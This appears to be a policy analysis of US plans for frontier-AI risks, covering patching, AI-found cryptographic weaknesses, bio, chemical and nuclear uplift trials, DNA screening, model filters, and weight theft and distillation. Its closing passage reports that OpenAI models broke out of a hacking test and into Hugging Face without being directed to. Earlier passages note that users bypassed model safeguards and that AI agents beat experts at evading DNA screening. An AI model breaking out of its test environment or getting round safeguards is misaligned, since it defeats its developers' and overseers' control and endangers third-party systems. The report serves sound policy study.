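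Hospitals, banks and utilities get offers of help instead. The order tells CISA to expand services that improve AI-based defences, and to make it easier for state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure to get security tools. These tools can include covered frontier models. The White House budget office also had to look for existing grants, but only for applicants developing AI tools to detect flaws, so a water utility would not qualify for money to replace an old controller.

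A rural hospital with two computer technicians probably needs help fixing software flaws more than it needs a longer list of them. It needs people to install the fixes, permission from the maker of its scanners to change their software, and spare machines to use in the meantime. A regional team shared by several hospitals might help more than giving each hospital access to Heron.

CISA would be the obvious agency to organise such teams, but its recent staff losses would make that difficult. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, created in October, is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators and AI companies. CISA had no part in the force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

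### Patches spread more slowly than discoveries

Models have made it much faster to find software flaws, but they have done less to speed up repairs. The software's maker has to write and test a patch, and then every user has to install it. A power company may be able to restart some equipment only during planned maintenance, perhaps twice a year. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then try to exploit that flaw before users install the patch.

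Attackers often exploit flaws before organisations install the patches. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows in March 2017, but two months later a worm called WannaCry exploited that flaw and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. In 2021, engineers discovered a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. The federal cyber review board estimated that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

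A plan should therefore judge the clearinghouse by the number of systems repaired, although this is harder to count than the number of flaws found. The plan should also include measures for the days before a patch is ready, such as disconnecting a controller from the internet and running the plant by hand, which utilities need to practise in advance. When the government knows that Heron can attack a common controller, it could ask Larkfield to base the release date on the share of plants that have installed the repair, instead of a fixed number of days. Some plants will never install it, so the target would have to be well below 100%.

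### What AI has done to cryptography

Thousands of products may rely on the same encryption mathematics, so a flaw in it is much harder to repair than a typical software flaw, which is a mistake that the programmer can correct.

Most secure internet connections have relied on one of two mathematical problems. RSA, a system from 1977, depends on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a problem about points on a curve and needs shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both. Nobody has built one, but spies can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them if one is built. NIST therefore published the first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers, in 2024, and governments have set deadlines as late as 2035 for adopting it, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs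 Knock on Encryption’s Door*.

In July 2026, while this change was under way, Anthropic published two results from its AI model Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum system for digital signatures, and the other improved attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that neither result affected any system in use, so there was little reason to keep them secret.

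The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because engineers are choosing new systems anyway. Rejecting HAWK before anyone uses it is much easier than removing it from a billion phones. Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) also explains why some of these results are hard to check. Anyone can test a complete attack by running it. For a small theoretical improvement, a computer can check the proof, but a human expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what its discoverer thinks it means.

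### The lattice results of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of finding certain points in a lattice. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is for digital signatures. Both use lattices with a repeating structure, which keeps their keys short but might also help an attacker.

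The papers include a new quantum attack that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. An exponential attack on a problem of size n takes roughly 2^n steps, while a quasi-polynomial one might take n^(log₂ n). If n is 1,024, the number of steps falls from a 309-digit number to a 31-digit one. The real formulas are more complicated, but the example shows how an attack can be a large theoretical advance and still be far too slow to use.

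The mathematics behind the new standards may be weaker than experts had thought, but not by enough to stop using them, as Johnson reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026). The NSA has not announced any plan to drop ML-KEM from its own move to post-quantum systems. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need "computational resources of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use, that it does not help ordinary computers, and that it does not affect lattices without the repeating structure.

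Moving to the new standards still makes sense even though one of their foundations has turned out weaker than expected, because a quantum computer able to run the lattice attack would also break RSA. But Otto reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) that researchers expect attacks to improve. That is a reason to build systems that let engineers swap algorithms without redesigning everything. Otto treats this flexibility as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm.

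### The unpublished weaknesses

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. It told operators of national-security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, starting by listing where they use older cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026). These operators already faced a 1 January deadline under the NSA's existing rules.

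Federal agencies gave the public mixed messages. The NSA wrote of "a significant threat", while a joint statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The NSA's full wording, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), described the discoveries together with the existing danger from quantum computers. The agency may therefore have meant a serious threat over the coming years, though few readers would have worked that out on the day.

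British and Australian agencies soon urged a faster transition to post-quantum cryptography too, as did eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said that officials had briefed the company and that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Many people confused these warnings with the lattice papers, which concern new encryption rather than today's, as the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) explained in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* Because so few facts were available, some people online speculated that banking security could collapse within days, according to Johnson.

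In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

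| Finding | What it affects | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK and AES, July 2026 | A proposed signature system and a reduced version of a cipher | The attacks themselves |
| Lattice papers, 30 November 2026 | Problems related to the new post-quantum standards | The attack and the proofs |
| Weaknesses disclosed on 2 December 2026 | Some cryptography in use today | That they exist |

The severity of the third set is still unknown. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had also made faster progress than expected, though less than the other two. If this account is right, the companies' reassurance and the NSA's urgency are both reasonable. An attack that nobody has carried out is no immediate threat, but an organisation may need years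 to replace its encryption.

### The reported request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request for a pause, and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the research and use it to break encryption.

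The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies did not mention a request in their joint statement. They defended their research by saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they announced safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Two separate news organisations reported the request, so it probably happened in some form, but an agency and a company could easily disagree about whether a conversation was a request to pause or advice to be careful.

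### The case against slowing research

Goldwasser wants companies to be careful about what they disclose, but she doesn't want them to slow the research. Her main reason is that people trust an encryption system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If experts stop trying, the system is no safer and its users know less about it. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies, so a pause in American laboratories would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in the subject, though her argument is common among cryptographers.

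The history of cryptography partly supports keeping newly discovered attacks secret. In the 1970s, researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Academics took more than 15 years to discover and publish it. If a secret could last that long today, nearly everyone would have changed their encryption before it came out. But it probably could not last that long, because the IBM researchers had very few rivals, while Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within the same few months.

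A short pause could still help if China's laboratories are some months behind and are more likely to steal results than to find them, since each new result gives them more to steal. This argument is stronger for research on older systems. Engineers already plan to retire RSA and elliptic curves, so a faster attack on either would tell them little beyond how much time they have. But if ML-KEM, one of the post-quantum standards, has a serious weakness, the world needs to know before it finishes installing it everywhere. A pause limited to attacks on the old systems would therefore be much easier to defend than a general pause on cryptography research, and it would leave alone most of the work that Goldwasser cares about.

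### A plan for dangerous discoveries

In November and December, the companies and the government mostly had to improvise. Executive Order 14409 has a process for testing models and a clearinghouse for software flaws, but no procedure for a mathematical discovery that weakens encryption everywhere.

The companies reported their findings to the NSA and to CAISI. The NSA has the best codebreakers in the country, but it also gathers intelligence by reading foreign communications, so it can benefit from a weakness it is supposed to help repair. For example, the NSA knew for years about the Windows flaw later exploited in the WannaCry attack, and used it for spying. Microsoft repaired the flaw only shortly before unknown hackers published the NSA's tool. Several agencies already decide together, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence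 work. A plan could require companies to tell NIST at the same time as the NSA, and bar the government from keeping this kind of discovery for its own use. It would also need a reporting deadline, perhaps a few days after the company's own experts check the result.

Deciding who else may know is harder. Experts outside the company have to confirm the discovery, and the makers of browsers, phones and operating systems need enough detail to choose what to replace first. Cloudflare's briefing and Britain's confirmation show that some outsiders already knew about the discovery by early December. Each additional person told makes a leak more likely, so most people should probably learn which systems are affected but not how the attack works. The model needs protection as well as the results, because anyone who steals it can probably use it to find the same weakness again. Anthropic and OpenAI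 seem to have recognised this, since they tightened security around both their most capable models and the findings.

The government could publish in stages. It would first issue a warning that lists the affected systems, so that a bank knows whether to start with its websites or its payment terminals. In December officials withheld even this list, perhaps because rivals would learn from it where to look. But withholding it protected very little once Prince had told everyone to assume the worst about RSA and elliptic curves. The method itself could stay secret until the most important systems have changed over. Researchers who find a software flaw often give the maker 90 days before they publish, but that would be far too short here, because Anthropic and OpenAI expect their own changeover to take until 2027 and some governments have scheduled theirs for 2035.

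The plan should still set a deadline for publishing the codebreaking method, which officials could extend only by giving reasons to someone outside the NSA, such as the congressional intelligence committees. Otherwise the method might stay secret indefinitely, and independent cryptographers could never check whether the new standards share the weakness. The deadline should also be moved earlier if someone else discovers the method or starts to use it.

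Plans could also address the government's legal power to keep cryptographic discoveries secret. In 1978 the NSA obtained a secrecy order under patent law on a Wisconsin professor's design for a cipher machine, but the government withdrew it after a public outcry. A few years later the agency settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it their papers before publication and were free to ignore its advice. That worked reasonably well when most of the researchers were academics who published a few papers a year. A company might find the advice harder to follow if its models and its competitors' models were making discoveries every week.

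## What plans could do about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Executive Order 14409's threshold measures only hacking ability, so it misses a model that helps someone make a nerve agent or grow a dangerous virus. Whether plans should cover such models depends partly on how much the models would help an attacker. Researchers cannot test this by letting volunteers build a weapon, so they give them harmless tasks that need similar skills, or ask experts to judge a written plan for making one.

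### Biological weapons: trials with novices

The largest laboratory trial found little benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. The tasks resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

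So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were also signs of a smaller benefit, such as 69% of the AI group succeeding at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do the work more than they needed information.

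AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, only ten people took all the written and multiple-choice tests, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

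These results are compatible if models are good at planning and analysis but cannot give users practical laboratory skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. According to the review, experts would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A trained biologist who lacks one speciality may therefore be more worrying than a complete beginner.

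Both experiments used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best, and little public evidence is available from newer ones. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether the company's new model helps a novice plan the re-creation of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, does. The trial was small, covered one virus, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result.

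A federal plan could fill this gap by paying for a larger version of Hong and colleagues' trial each year, using current models. That would be a big job for an office as small as CAISI, since the original took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. But without new trials, officials in 2027 will be judging that year's models using student results from 2025.

### What the developers' ratings mean

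Anthropic and OpenAI both treat their recent models as potentially able to help a novice make a known weapon, but not able to replace the experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls these two levels of capability CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could significantly help someone with a background such as a science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. A CB-2 model could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses similar levels, "High" and "Critical", and rates Astra as High.

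The companies base the lower rating partly on tests like these:

| Test | Model | Model's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | Mythos 5.1 | 58% | 22% (average) |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 22% (average) |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 54% (80th percentile) |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | GPT-6 Astra | 48% | 36% (80th percentile) |
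| Hands-on know-how | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 80% (experts' most common answers) |

Astra scored 63% on the know-how questions, or 90% if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI calculates the second score because Astra refused so many of the questions. These tests are becoming less useful as models improve, and OpenAI may retire two of them. Another limitation is that they measure how well a model answers questions, and the novices in Hong and colleagues' study had models that already did this well.

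The evidence on new weapons is slightly more reassuring. Astra fell short of OpenAI's thresholds on all four of the company's current tests of biological design, but OpenAI calls its method for setting those thresholds preliminary. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. The model also made mistakes that a novice would probably miss, such as presenting guesses as real figures.

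In another of Anthropic's exercises, five teams had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' work from that of general biologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise was small and had a benign goal, but it bears on whether a model can replace rare specialists, which is what CB-2 is supposed to measure. In June, Anthropic had called its decision to keep the earlier Mythos 5 below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

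The lower ratings are precautionary and do not establish that a model is dangerous. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, as High without definitive evidence, and Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether a model has reached CB-1. A government plan could use these ratings as an early warning, but a trigger with legal consequences would need a threshold that the companies cannot change themselves.

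### Chemical weapons

There is much less evidence on chemistry. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because a biological attack could be worse, and uses the results to rate both kinds of danger together. Anthropic asked chemists to assess Mythos 5.1. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero, the score for a model no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search. It is hard to conclude much from so few experts with such different answers.

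Past attacks suggest knowledge is only part of the difficulty. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, but its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed just over a dozen people. Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so their worst case is smaller than a pandemic.

A plan for chemical weapons could concentrate on ingredients and antidotes. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for American companies. Until July 2023, when Congress let the power lapse, CISA could order chemical plants to guard dangerous stocks and check their staff against terrorist watch lists. If models like Heron make expert advice easier to get, guarding the ingredients becomes more important. The health department already keeps nerve-agent antidotes at more than a thousand sites around the country, because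 victims may need them within minutes.

### Nuclear weapons and the Anthropic classifier

AI advice probably matters least for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are very expensive to make, and governments guard them closely. Designing the bomb may be easier. In the 1960s, the government laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. A model could still help a government that already has the material.

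Outsiders cannot judge how useful an AI model would be to someone trying to build a nuclear weapon, because the correct answers are secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is generally classified from the moment someone creates it, even outside the government. A developer's engineers therefore cannot write a good test or tell whether a model's answer is dangerously accurate. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads, can do both.

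The NNSA and Anthropic found a way to use this knowledge without disclosing it. The agency's specialists spent about a year testing Claude models, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could use outside classified buildings. Anthropic generated artificial conversations from the list and used them to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It should allow a student's questions about reactors but flag requests for a weapon design. When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it had sorted 96% of conversations correctly in early tests.

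This is a promising model for other secret subjects, since the company benefits from the government's knowledge without learning most of it. But artificial conversations are easier to sort than conversations with a user who is trying to hide something. The classifier also protects only the services that run it, and the NNSA has no general power to make other developers adopt it.

The Atomic Energy Act might give the government more power over AI models than it has used so far. In 1979 officials used the Act to persuade a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere. It is unclear whether they could use the Act to hold back a model that works out nuclear secrets on its own. A plan should settle that question before such a model exists.

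### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs to buy DNA. Many suppliers compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a real laboratory with a good reason to want the DNA. Screening works whether the buyer's instructions came from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague, and it does not require AI companies to cooperate.

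AI may also make screening easier to evade. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents did better than the median expert on tasks that involved evading screening. Mythos 5.1 did less well in Anthropic's test, where it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic doubts that success in the test would mean success in a laboratory. Suppliers will need to keep testing their screening software against new models.

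The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA reproduces, recommended that all institutions with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also called for enforcement instead of voluntary promises, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers so that a buyer turned away by one company cannot just go to another.

The government has since adopted a DNA screening policy for federally funded science, but only Congress can cover everyone else, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* This gap is serious because terrorists are unlikely to rely on federal research grants. Funding agencies have power over their grantees, but no agency has a general power to make suppliers screen orders from private buyers.

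A screening law has better prospects than most AI legislation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds support in both parties and in the industry, though gridlock in Congress remains an obstacle. Suppliers that screen have a reason to want a law, since they bear costs that less careful competitors avoid. Hopkins also suggests that requiring foreign suppliers to screen before they can sell in the United States could spread the practice abroad without a treaty. NIST could provide tests of whether a company's screening works.

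### Filters on the models

Developers can also stop a model from answering risky questions. Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to anyone and has filters that block risky biology. Vetted scientists can use Mythos 5.1, which answers more of their questions. The company pays people to report ways around its filters.

Filters can work as soon as a model goes on sale, but they inevitably block some legitimate research, because vaccine and weapons research can begin with the same question. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study also easily bypassed the safeguards used in 2025, although developers have strengthened them since. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters.

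Developers have nearly all the power to reduce these risks, and the government can mostly offer knowledge. The Department of Homeland Security knows more than developers do about which groups are seeking weapons, and the Department of Health and Human Services knows which laboratories do legitimate work on dangerous germs. An agency could maintain a list of verified laboratories that every developer could use, so that scientists would not have to prove their credentials to each company. Rosen and Covino propose that CAISI write standards for detecting biological misuse of a model after its release.

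### Vaccines, detection and stockpiles

Prevention may not stop every attack, and natural outbreaks will certainly occur. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), therefore covers detecting an outbreak, tracing its source and recovering from it, as well as preventing an attack. The title refers to the idea that an attacker has less reason to strike a country that can quickly contain the damage.

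The Department of Health and Human Services has the knowledge and authority to do much of this work. It monitors disease, approves drugs and vaccines, pays companies to develop them, and keeps a national stockpile that includes enough smallpox vaccine for every American. It can do all this without an AI developer's permission, but it needs money and consistent policy. In August 2025 the department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, because its leaders doubted the technology's safety and effectiveness against respiratory viruses. mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to redesign for a new virus, so a plan for engineered diseases would have to revive this work or find an equally fast alternative.

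AI can also help defenders. Rosen and Covino want AI companies to devote some of their computing power to defensive research, including biosecurity. The Energy Department would also buy access to frontier models and use them for safety research in secure buildings.

### What remains of the 2024 and 2025 plans

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (Executive Office of the President, October 2024) was more definite about testing than anything now publicly in force. It gave the NNSA 120 days to seek to build the capacity to test AI models for nuclear risks. The Energy Department then had to complete its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of the NNSA receiving it, and to tell the president every year whether any model needed corrective action.

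Biden's memorandum ordered a roadmap for classified tests of AI models in biology and chemistry. The roadmap had to include precautions against the tests being mistaken for weapons development, a risk because the United States has promised by treaty not to develop biological weapons. But the memorandum gave no agency the power to require developers to hand over a model. Trump's NSPM-11 has since replaced the memorandum.

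| Measure | October 2024 memorandum | July 2025 Action Plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical testing | Voluntary tests of at least two models within 180 days; a roadmap for classified tests within 210 days | CAISI to lead tests with developers and expert agencies; no deadline | Voluntary agreements between CAISI and developers; unclear whether classified tests continue |
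| Nuclear testing | NNSA capacity within 120 days; yearly reports to the president | Included in CAISI's work with expert agencies | Unclear whether the NNSA must still test models |
| DNA screening | Agencies to support better screening tools | Required for institutions with federal research funding | A policy for federally funded science; no general law |
| Sharing data on suspicious DNA customers | Not included | White House science office to bring suppliers together | Unclear |

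The NNSA and the national laboratories still have the experts, so some testing may well continue out of public view. But without a published requirement to test, it could end whenever a budget or a director changes. The House bill for a nuclear evaluation programme at the NNSA would make the testing harder to end.

### How much proof to wait for

People who want plans to concentrate on hacking can point to stronger evidence of danger there. In the British government's test, GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened network in every run it completed, while the best laboratory trial in biology found no significant effect. The US government has few people who can test models, so it makes sense to use them where the danger is clearest. Strict limits on biology would also slow medical research, which could lead to deaths.

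Others think the possible harm is too great to wait. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the government needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. Technology companies have also warned of the danger, according to Euronews' *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors* (2026). AI models can also improve suddenly, as they did at hacking between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

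Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological attack that kills 10 million people, which averages to 10,000 deaths a year. If AI made such an attack 1.4 times as likely, it would add an average of 4,000 deaths a year. An effect too small for a trial of 153 people to detect could therefore still matter a great deal. But the 1.4 comes from Hong and colleagues' trial, where it applies to single laboratory tasks rather than whole attacks, and the plausible range for it includes no effect. This kind of argument can also justify almost any restriction if the odds are invented and the imagined disaster is large enough.

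The two sides can agree on some measures before they settle this. DNA screening, disease monitoring and vaccines would be worth having even if AI gave attackers no help, so thin evidence about AI is a poor reason to delay them. Evidence matters more for measures that restrict models. A plan could require filters and customer checks if a laboratory trial showed that AI clearly helps novices. It could also hold back a model's general release if government testers found that the model could replace rare weapons specialists. Holding back a release should not wait for laboratory proof, because a vaccine takes months to make and nobody can recall an open model. Congress would have to grant the power to enforce either restriction.

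## What plans could do about stolen models and models that act outside their limits

Filters, customer checks and delayed releases work only while a developer controls its model. The developer loses that control if someone steals a copy of the model, or if the model starts doing things that nobody authorised. Both can happen on the developer's own computers months before release, so a government review just before release may come too late.

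### How rivals copy a model

A model's weights are a large file, and anyone who has the file has the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An employee with access to the file could steal it, or a hacker could break into the computers that hold it. The file's size helps defenders a little, because they can slow down its transfer. Anthropic, for example, limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which gives its staff more time to notice a theft.

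No theft of a frontier model's weights seems to have become public by December 2026. In the nearest case, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Such files could help a rival build better computers for AI, but they would not give it Google's models.

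Distillation means training one model to imitate another's answers. A company can do this to a rival's model without breaking in, by sending it a huge number of questions and saving the answers. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use. The copy is only approximate, and a rival can distill only a model it can question. Larkfield's Heron would therefore be fairly safe from distillation until people outside the company could use it, but a thief could still steal its weights before then.

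American developers have complained about distillation since January 2025, when OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

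In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the same three companies that Anthropic had, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and saves them a lot of time and money.

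Outsiders can't easily judge how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models, since their developers also do original research. The accusation of theft is awkward for American companies, which trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Johnson calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems fraught.

Distillation is also hard to stop. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that developers may be able to block direct attempts fairly easily, but that rivals can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Those people may have done nothing unusual, so developers would have no suspicious account to close. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

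### Why a stolen model defeats controls on access

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals Heron's weights during the government's 30-day review. Larkfield's filters, customer checks and account bans run on Larkfield's servers, so none of them affects the stolen copy. The thief can retrain Heron to answer every request, and Larkfield can't see how the copy is used or shut it down. The plan was meant to give defenders such as water utilities a head start, but the thief would have Heron before they did.

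Export controls would still help somewhat, since running a large model for many users takes a lot of advanced chips. But an intelligence service that wanted Heron only for hacking could manage with far fewer.

A distilled copy is usually weaker than the original, but it may spread much further. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download whatever abilities it gained from Fable, as Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. Anthropic's rules about who may use Fable do not bind those users.

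A mitigation plan therefore needs to cover what happens after a theft. Since nobody can get the weights back, officials would have to assume that criminals can already buy Heron. They could immediately give every utility and hospital that can use Heron access to it, instead of a few dozen trusted partners, and move up repairs to the systems it can attack. This depends on Larkfield reporting a suspected theft within hours, before it has confirmed the theft. The company would have good commercial reasons to wait, so the plan should include a promise to keep early reports confidential.

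### Section 4(c) of NSPM-11

The government's main measure against theft is in section 4(c) of NSPM-11. The White House gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop security partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI, including from malicious distillation. The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center.

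If Larkfield joined, the agencies could help it in several ways:

- They could tell the company which foreign groups are trying to get into its network.
- Government hackers could join its staff in testing its defences.
- They could help vet employees, since an employer cannot see what intelligence agencies know about an applicant's ties to a foreign government.
- They could help secure its data centres, both from hackers and from intruders on the premises.
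- They could pay for, or take part in, security research that no company could do alone.
- They could give it technical support like that which defence contractors already receive.

The White House wrote that partnerships "may include" these things, so the agencies could comply by doing much less. It did not set a security level that Larkfield has to reach, or say what happens if a company with poor security declines to join. It is also unclear whether the agencies met the October deadline. Partners would want intelligence like the September warning about distillation, but the agencies made that warning public. CISA, which helped write it, has no role in section 4(c).

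Vetting is probably the most delicate part. Ding's case shows that insiders are a real danger, but many of the best AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, including in China, and a company that treated them all as suspects would lose people it needs. A reasonable compromise would be to vet only the people who can copy the weights, and to keep that group small.

Rosen and Covino had asked for more specific measures a month before Trump signed the memorandum. They judge that most frontier companies are vulnerable to capable governments and criminals, who might want the companies' training data and research methods as well as the weights. They want the White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to speed up technical standards for high-security data centres. They also recommend funding research on tamper-resistant hardware and confidential computing, which protects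 data even while a chip is processing it, so that someone who controls the machine cannot read the weights.

Since nobody knows what such protection would cost, Rosen and Covino propose starting with a small trial in which the agencies and industry run models under advanced security. The NSA would also extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and their data centres to help them detect attacks. Section 4(c) allows for much of this, but not for the standards, which may be the most useful part. If a standard were published, a defence contract could require Larkfield to meet it, and Congress could later make it binding on everyone. NSPM-11 orders baseline security practices only for the national-security agencies themselves.

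Even at a company that can afford very strict security, researchers who have to ask permission to open a model will do fewer experiments, including on safety. The strictest rules should therefore apply only to the few models whose loss would do the most damage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The government can try to catch a person who steals a model, but models can also break into systems without any person directing them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's models did this when they broke out of a test of their hacking ability and into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the main model was a research model OpenAI never intended to release, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity.

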